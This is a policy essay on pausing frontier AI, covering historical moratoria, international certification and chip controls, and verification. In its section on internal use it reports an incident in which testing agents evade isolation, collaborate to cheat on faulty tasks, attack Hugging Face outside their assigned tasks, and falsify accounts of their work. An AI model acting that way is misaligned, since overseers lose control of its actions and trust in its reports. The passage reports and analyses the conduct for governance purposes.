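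The government imposed the pause by withholding its money, which required no new law but left private and foreign laboratories that took no American grants unaffected. Agencies could also exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21, of which 10 received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

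It was hard to decide which projects the pause covered. The NIH asked scientists to judge whether their own work fell under it, and an informal committee inside the agency advised on proposals. Reviewers let one group of experiments on hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan go ahead because they did not think the experiments met the pause's definition. Some of the hybrids later made genetically altered mice sicker, as the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know recounts in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Critics disputed officials' claim that this was not gain-of-function research. When a rule depends on what an experiment will probably do, the people applying it can be too optimistic. An AI pause that covered only models "expected" to be dangerous would have the same weakness, which is one reason to use a cruder threshold such as FLOP.

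The pause ended on 19 December 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) linked the decision to a new framework for reviewing proposals that might create a potential pandemic virus. The 2014 statement had said the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, but not how long that would take.

### Nuclear tests

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty obliged them to stop. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away, but small underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and discover how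 much it had exaggerated the size of its arsenal.

After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the talks stopped for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency. According to the Arms Control Association, they resumed under Kennedy in spring 1961 but soon stalled again over inspections. The American military was pressing for new tests. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security, while Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings about abandoning it.

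The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 by starting a long series of tests, which included the largest bomb ever exploded. Four days later, Kennedy ordered US underground tests to resume. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have started preparing while the moratorium was still in force. An AI developer could similarly use a pause to collect chips and data and design its next model, then start an enormous training run the day the pause ended.

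That same month Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which would not require inspections. The Soviet Union refused, but in the summer of 1963 the three governments took less than a month to agree on a similar treaty, which also covered tests underwater and in space. They succeeded largely because they left out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to verify.

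The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, because testing underground cost much more. The US State Department says it had little practical effect on weapons development but set an important precedent for arms control. Compliance was imperfect, since some underground tests leaked radioactive dust across borders. American officials noted Soviet "technical violations", but a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Both sides apparently preferred tolerating small breaches to losing the treaty.

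### Offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month ban on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet. Of the pauses discussed here, this comes closest to a government halting a whole commercial industry, although wells already producing oil could keep operating.

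The department seemed to have everything it needed to enforce the order. Companies could not drill without its permits, and it knew where the rigs were, just as aviation regulators knew where the planes were when they grounded the 737 MAX. A statute also allowed a moratorium if drilling would create an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm, as Schiff (2010) explained in *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*.

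Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued ten days after the order. Other companies joined, and on 22 June the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, 2010). The judge, Martin Feldman, accepted that one rig had failed disastrously, but found that the department had not explained why this made every other deepwater rig an immediate danger, or why it had set the threshold at 500 feet. The department's safety report also implied that outside engineers had approved the moratorium, when several of them opposed it.

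The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) called parts of the decision "astonishing" and objected that Feldman had ignored the emergency and given too little weight to Congress's intent that drilling stop when necessary to protect the environment. The criticism has some force, because oil was still pouring into the Gulf and nobody yet knew exactly what had gone wrong. But the companies could fairly object to idling their rigs because of another company's accident.

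An appeals court refused to revive the moratorium. On 12 July Salazar replaced it with a second one, supported by more evidence, that was based on the rigs' equipment instead of water depth but affected mostly the same rigs. He lifted it on 12 October, after the department had issued new safety rules, but the first permit for a comparable new well did not come until the end of February 2011. Some owners moved their rigs abroad in the meantime. Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, but a higher court later reversed him because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

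Suppose the US government stopped all large training runs after one company's agents escaped from a test environment. Tarn could make Hornbeck's argument and ask what the escape showed about Tarn's own safeguards. The government would have a much better answer if it had tested several developers' systems and found the same flaw in each. It could then limit the order to companies that had not fixed the flaw and let each resume training once it had.

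### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers (Aguirre 2024, *The Pause Letter*). No leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI.

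The 2023 letter resembled Berg's in form, but most of the people who signed it had no large model to stop training. Berg and his colleagues gave up experiments they could have done themselves and asked others to do the same. The 2023 letter also gave no test for whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", so developers could not be sure which training runs it covered. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not quickly agree to one, but no government had a law ready for imposing one.

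The conditions for resuming were vague too. Developers were supposed to use the six months to write shared safety rules, but the institute said that dealing with the risks would undoubtedly take longer. In response to fears that other countries would catch up, it said six months was too short for that. This was a reasonable response to concerns about other countries, but it was less reassuring to an American company whose nearest rival was only a few months behind.

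The letter produced no pause, but Aguirre credited it with starting a worldwide debate, and the institute said that UNESCO had used it to press governments to act faster on AI ethics.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The pauses that held, even temporarily, involved few decision-makers. A few dozen flu researchers could agree among themselves, and three governments could stop all their nuclear tests. Frontier AI also has fairly few decision-makers, with about five leading developers by Khan's count. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a short pause within the United States could take advantage of the country's majority share of frontier development. But the nuclear moratorium shows that a pause can fail even with three participants if one decides it would gain more by leaving.

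It also helps if the people who would have to stop work support the pause. AI has moved closer to the situation of 1974 in this respect. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter about being able to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Pachocki later wrote that he did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But the employees wanted the means to slow down and, unlike Berg's committee, did not promise to stop work themselves.

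The US government could enforce the pauses in virus research and drilling because it controlled the money or permits. It is less clear how much such control mattered in the recombinant DNA case. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes concern that the 1976 guidelines did not bind research without government funding, but Grace found that companies apparently followed them anyway. Those companies had little money at stake compared with the oil industry, which went to court within ten days. Frontier developers are much more like the oil companies. They get their money from investors and customers, so the US government has no research grant to withhold, and it has no general system of training permits. To enforce a pause, it would have to use its power over chips or market access, or pass a new law.

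Outsiders can observe only part of AI development. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but as with the chip audits Belfield described, an outsider could see that the chips were busy without knowing what they were computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also restrict research, because new algorithms could let developers do the same training with fewer chips. Research is much harder to observe than a data centre. When OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after the break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders mostly had to take the company's word for it. In this respect, training is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one. Governments could follow the example of the 1963 test ban and start by limiting only the largest training runs, but companies would then have a reason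 to shift work to whatever the agreement left out.

Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the last condition, an agreed way to resume. Biologists could sort experiments by risk and require weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. They could test that survival rate, and for the strictest category their tests had to include feeding the bacteria to animals. AI developers have proposed limits that would loosen as safeguards improve, but have not agreed on what a developer would have to demonstrate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a long international halt that would end once people had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, which it predicts would take years or decades. The longest pause in the table lasted just over three years and applied to 21 projects, nearly half of which received exemptions.

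## Using market access to enforce rules between countries

Congress could make every American developer slow down at once, but it has no authority over developers in China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint is still the rational choice for both countries. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) added the condition that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained too. A treaty can't provide that confidence about a country that refuses to sign it, but the countries that do sign can make staying out expensive by refusing to buy that country's AI products or sell it chips.

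### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and eleven colleagues developed this idea in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization, which would work as follows:

1. Its members agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's own rules and regulators meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do. It does not license companies or individual AI projects.
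3. Members ban imports from uncertified countries if AI forms part of the product or its supply chain.
4. Members can also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

A country might have to impose both bans itself to keep its certificate, which would stop it from reselling chips to outsiders.

If Tarn moves to a country with no AI regulator, it can no longer sell Heron in any member country, even if Heron is safe. Tarn then has a reason to lobby its new government for stricter rules, whereas companies usually lobby for looser ones. The scheme is unfair to a careful developer in a badly governed country, but it means the international body does not have to inspect every company in the world.

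The proposal covers only civilian AI. This would make it easier for governments to accept, but a military laboratory could train a dangerous model without its country losing the certificate.

Belfield suggested a version that relies on inputs alone. An International AI Agency would certify national regulatory systems, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would keep advanced chips out of countries without a certificate. This would be simpler to enforce, because a customs officer can recognise a crate of chips more easily than a product that an AI helped to design. A year after Trager's proposal, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it was too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verification or an international monopoly would be the most feasible way to govern AI.

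### What earlier trade restrictions achieved

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the closest precedent. From 1990 its members had to refuse imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries, and stopped buying refrigerators and air conditioners that contained them. A country that had not joined could avoid the bans by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits.

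China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, but joined in 1991 and 1992 after richer members agreed to help pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Every UN member had joined by 2009. It is hard to say how much the protocol's trade bans contributed, because developing countries also got a ten-year grace period and industry found affordable substitutes. A country that gave up a more capable AI model would have no such substitute.

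The members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A ban on everything made with uncertified AI would run into the same problem, since nobody can tell from a shipment of medicine which model helped discover it. Blocking access to the model itself would be much more practical.

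The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and restricts trade in chemicals according to how dangerous they are. Members may not supply the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 they have also refused to trade a second group with non-members, and they require a certificate of peaceful use before exporting a third group to them. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Membership has since grown from 87 countries to 193.

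Some governments stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention despite the restrictions on their chemical trade, because they cared more about the weapons or about their neighbours. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and inspectors later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

American aviation ratings also resemble Trager's scheme in that the FAA judges a foreign country's regulator, not its airlines. Since 1992 it has put each country it assesses in Category 1 if the regulator meets international standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and the ratings work because airlines badly want to fly there. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating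 in April 2015, after the Indian regulator hired more inspectors. Mexico, which the FAA downgraded in 2021, took more than two years to regain its rating. The ratings improved compliance more than participation, because nearly every country already belonged to the international aviation body.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. It named 15 uncooperative countries and territories in June 2000, added others the next year, and had removed all 23 by October 2006. It now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to improve and a "black list" for the worst cases. Grey-listing makes banks wary of a country, even though it is not a formal sanction. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average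 of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), although it has only about 40 members. An AI body could use a grey list like the FATF's to give a country time to hire inspectors before it lost access to chips. But critics complain that governments pass the laws the FATF calls for and then fail to enforce them, and an AI body that mostly checked statutes would have the same problem.

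### Checking a slowdown across borders

Fortune (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies asked in July for ways to verify a slowdown, and wanted governments to coordinate internationally to build them. The first step is to define what to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn goals into concrete claims that another country can test. For example, inspectors could try to disprove the claim that "no company in China will start a training run above 10^26 FLOP before January", while "China is slowing down" is too vague to test.

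**Reports of large training runs** are the cheapest method. They reveal honest developers' plans and give inspectors figures to compare with electricity use and chip purchases. A secret run will not appear in them, but the omission can itself be a breach if anyone finds the run.

**Inspections of data centres** can establish how many chips a site has and whether that matches the declared number. Large sites are hard to hide. Belfield expected the biggest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Nuclear inspections offer a model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect facilities to verify compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

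Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model also produces huge numbers of answers during training. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about biology, where a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Negotiators never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because companies feared for their commercial secrets. AI developers would have the same fear about inspectors who could see their code or weights.

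**Chip tracking** follows each chip from the factory to its owner. Belfield proposed unique identification numbers, a registry and random audits. The registry does not have to be perfect, as a rough calculation shows. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

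or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips it lasts a little over three months. With 1,000 stolen chips it would take eight years, so auditors can afford to lose track of a few.

Governments must lose track of fewer AI chips than they do now. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many H100s, connected in one place, could finish the training run in three weeks. A registry also cannot track chips that a country makes for itself unless that country lets inspectors into its factories.

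**On-chip methods** use the hardware itself to provide some of the evidence. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025. More ambitious designs would record what a chip computes or limit how many chips can work together.

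A location check does not reveal what the chip is computing, and most chips already in use lack the more ambitious features. An owner with a laboratory and plenty of time might also tamper with the hardware. Politics may be a larger obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied. China is unlikely to accept American chips that report to an American server, so the two countries would probably have to design the feature together. Shih and colleagues discuss how to do such research so that both sides trust the result, and acknowledge that existing methods vary in maturity.

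**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that instruments can't detect, such as an order to keep two sets of records. They may also be the best source of information about algorithmic research. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for legal protection for employees who report dangers and for secure channels for governments to share information about models. Legal protection does little in a country that treats such reports as espionage, so a lack of reports there isn't evidence of compliance.

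The number of people worth watching is small. *Article IX*, a commentary on a draft treaty, quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. If many of them suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs, other governments might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. Such changes would be only a clue, however, and AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

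These methods work best together. A government that wanted to hide a large training run would have to obtain untracked chips, disguise the electricity they used and keep hundreds of employees quiet. Even then, the methods could miss a smaller run that used a better algorithm. Belfield also warned that his approach would be much less appealing if developers learned to spread training across many distant sites.

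### Chips as a reward for accepting oversight

A country without its own advanced chip industry has a strong reason to accept inspections in return for chips. President Biden's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy advanced chips, with close allies at the top and China at the bottom. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, recommended keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips as leverage in negotiations.

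China is a harder case. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell it high-end chips if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). He did not ask for oversight of Chinese training runs. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) identified nothing that China had given in return, and predicted that Beijing would make customers keep using chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

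The rules that followed in January 2026 did require Chinese buyers to show that they had sufficient security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. The buyers then held off completing their purchases on guidance from Beijing. If China hesitates over conditions as light as these, it seems unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors in return for chips alone. The offer of chips will also lose value as Huawei's own chips improve.

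Giving countries chips as a reward for slowing AI development also makes cheating easier, because a country could stockpile the chips and then expel the inspectors. Members could reduce this risk by instead renting out computing power from data centres on their own territory. They could then cut off access within hours if a customer country cheated, but the customer would have to trust them not to cut it off for unrelated reasons. That trust may be hard to establish after the order against Fable 5.

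### What a small market can do alone

Britain has a respected testing body and a large economy, but Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) conclude in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that its international leverage is limited. It lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

The threat of losing a market deters a developer only if the market is worth more to it than breaking the rules. Britain produces about 3 per cent of the world's output. If Tarn earned 3 per cent of its revenue there, it could leave with little effect on its growth, while British hospitals and banks would lose Heron. Anthropic's refusal to let British testers see Mythos 5.1 before its release suggests that a company may have little fear of losing a market that size.

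Britain has some direct authority because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A rule about training would apply to DeepMind's work there whether or not it sold anything to British customers, although Google could move some of the work abroad. Britain also has influence as a host, having persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI safety at its 2023 summit. A small country could gain much more influence from its market by refusing the same models as the EU and a few others, as it would under certification. It would then have to follow the group's decisions, including ones it disliked.

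### Whether trade law would allow it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat one member's products worse than another's, and generally not to ban imports or exports. A ban on AI from uncertified countries appears to breach both promises, so its defenders would need an exception.

In the WTO's best-known case on certifying countries, the United States refused shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the aim was legitimate but ruled against the way the United States had pursued it. American officials had required other countries to adopt nearly the same programme that American fishing boats followed, negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries, and denied a proper hearing to countries they refused to certify.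 They had also turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe equipment if it came from an uncertified country's waters. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

Trager's scheme could meet those requirements if the certifying body gave reasons for its decisions, heard appeals and accepted different national systems that achieved the same level of safety. The scheme is weakest in the case of Tarn, the careful developer in a country without a regulator. To be safe, members would probably need to let Tarn prove that Heron met the standards, so they would have to inspect some companies after all.

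Which WTO agreement applies depends on how the model reaches the customer. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers rules about goods, such as a safety standard for the AI in an imported car. It allows rules that protect safety or national security if they restrict trade no more than necessary, and it favours rules based on international standards. But a standard only counts as international if it comes from a body that every WTO member can join. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement's standard as international because new countries needed an invitation to join the agreement. Standards set by a closed group of AI powers would face the same objection.

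Access to Heron through an API is probably a service. Services come under a separate agreement, which has its own exceptions for measures that protect public order and human life. Governments have not tested those exceptions on dangerous software. A government would have a better case if it applied the same tests to its own developers.

The security exception is broader. It lets a country do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Governments long argued that each country could decide for itself when the exception applied. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether an emergency exists, and in 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that security justified its steel tariffs. A wave of cyberattacks by escaped AI agents might count as an emergency,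 but a general worry that AI could become dangerous probably would not. A binding UN Security Council resolution would settle the matter, but the United States and China can each veto one.

A country that lost a World Trade Organization case could, for now, avoid the consequences by appealing and leaving the dispute unresolved. The organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. Retaliation is a more immediate danger. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Members of an AI agreement would have to be willing to accept similar retaliation.

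### Where governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

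Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the same summit dealt with tariffs, coal and rare earths, and extended a trade truce by two months. Neither government appears to have made any of this trade depend on limits to AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual slowdown. They also argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The threat therefore has to come with an offer that lets China catch up or share in the benefits, and it would be difficult to win support for such an offer in Washington.

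Amodei prefers to begin with a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. They would gradually admit other countries that met their standards, and ideally the whole world would join. This resembles Trager's scheme, but Amodei's conditions go beyond safety. Members would also have to reject the use of AI for repression, so China could pass every safety test and still not qualify under its present political system.

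The coalition therefore uses chips both to stay ahead of China and to enforce safety rules, and these purposes conflict. If democracies withhold chips whatever China does, China loses nothing more by ignoring the rules. To reward China for accepting inspections, they would have to sell it chips that Amodei wants to keep from it. He could reply that an authoritarian government with powerful AI is one of the dangers, and that a lead gives democracies more room to be careful. That is a serious argument for the coalition, but a slowdown that included China would need a different bargain.

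Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including countries the coalition distrusts. Ryan wants a broader body, with the United Nations involved, to have the power to certify dangerous systems, and wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help write the standards. The Trump administration told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it promised to work with allies on export controls, but Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that in practice the administration mainly pressed them to adopt American AI.

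Some American analysts oppose AI arms control altogether. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses how much AI could add to a state's power. That makes cheating on a treaty tempting, and a democracy with a free press would probably find it harder to cheat than China would. This objection is strongest against a treaty that relies on promises, and weaker if the treaty starts with large data centres and lets members restore their own programmes quickly when inspectors lose access.

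Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Ryan draws on the history of the Biological Weapons Convention to argue that if verification is difficult, governments should start designing it early. The convention's members spent years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The tests of location software, chip registries and shared inspections do not require a treaty, and the new US-China dialogue could begin with them.

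## What a market block does not reach

Suppose a government keeps Heron off the market with an order that survives every court challenge. Tarn's engineers could still run Heron in their own offices, and an attacker could look for an equally capable model from somebody else. The water plants might be little safer, and the utilities that wanted to use Heron to find flaws in their systems would have lost it.

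### Use inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by launching tens of thousands of agents, models set up to carry out long tasks on their own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal model. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine what had gone wrong, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

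OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they worked together on ways to cheat. On 11 July about 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring software worked. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

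No rule about sales would have prevented this attack. The White House had limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers until 7 July, about when the tests began, but OpenAI could run tests without customers. The attack was also faster than any legal procedure. It wound down on 12 July, and the FRONTIER Act would give an evaluator 72 hours just to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent danger.

Internal use can also speed up AI research. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release an exploratory model called Model 2, but that its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A ban on selling Model 2 would not affect that work.

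Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that by late November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

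If a government blocked only releases, more developers could end up keeping their models in-house. A developer that expected a refusal could use its model internally for research and sell the resulting products. Fewer outsiders would then get to test the model itself.

Existing laws and proposals differ widely in how they treat internal use:

| Law or proposal | Rules on internal use | Can officials stop it? |
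|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | licensed evaluators examine it at very large developers | yes, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | pauses advanced development altogether | yes |
| Anthropic's framework | risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | unclear |
| California's SB 53 | large developers send the state summaries of their own risk assessments | no |
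| EU AI Act | lawyers disagree, because of the research exemption | disputed |
| China's generative AI measures | none | not under these rules |

The attack on Hugging Face apparently did far less damage than the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk requires, so the Secretary would have had to argue that something much worse was about to happen. Anthropic wants an agency to be able to act when models "as deployed" pose a significant catastrophic risk, but does not say whether this covers models deployed only to a company's own staff.

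Anthropic's framework might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. It covers theft of or tampering with weights, catastrophic harm, and loss of control that injures or kills someone. The category closest to the attack is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but this counts only if it materially increases the catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of what the agent had done in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

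Anthropic's main remedy is a duty to secure the whole development environment against insiders as well as outsiders and to test the defences regularly. The duty applies before anything goes wrong, and an escaping agent poses many of the same problems as a malicious employee. But the developer has to guess which weaknesses a new model could find.

METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents and trace their causes, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would mainly help prevent the next incident. The July investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The researchers stood by their conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some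 decisions about drafting and redaction. A law requiring developers to let investigators in would largely remove that problem.

Rules on training can prevent more harm than a market block, since nobody can misuse a model that a developer never trains. The licence Salvador proposed for large training runs would apply before internal use began, but only to runs the authority knew about.

### Open weights and the length of the delay

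No government can retrieve the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. So a block on a closed model protects the public only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability.

Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. In the latest estimate, Raschka calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

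The gap seems longer for cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in August, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October. The best open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes another test, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Because the model's weights are already public, no government can now withdraw that ability.

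If Heron goes on sale on 1 May and the cyber gap is six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent should appear in November. Refusing the release in April would gain about half a year. Withdrawing Heron on 1 August would gain only three or four months, because the gap starts when Heron becomes available. If the gap is Raschka's 93 days instead, the equivalent would arrive on 2 August and the withdrawal would gain one day.

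These figures may understate how long a refusal delays the spread of a model's abilities. They compare open-weight models with closed ones on the market, and the models that developers have not released are further ahead. Some developers also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the largest known attempt to distil its models, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. Other companies cannot distil a model they cannot reach, so keeping Heron off the market might delay its imitators. On the other hand, an open-weight model can have a lower benchmark average and still have caught up on the one ability that matters.

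The obvious remedy is to test open-weight models before developers publish them, and to forbid publication if they do badly enough. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would probably achieve little on its own. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so a ban would remove the weaker American models and leave the Chinese ones that were almost three months ahead. China could apply such a rule to its own developers, but its filing measures do not mention publishing weights.

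Security duties also matter, because a thief who copied Heron's weights and posted them online would turn a closed model into an open-weight one. Anthropic also wants developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to each other. Both measures could lengthen the gap, but neither would stop a company from training an equally capable model independently.

### Foreign suppliers

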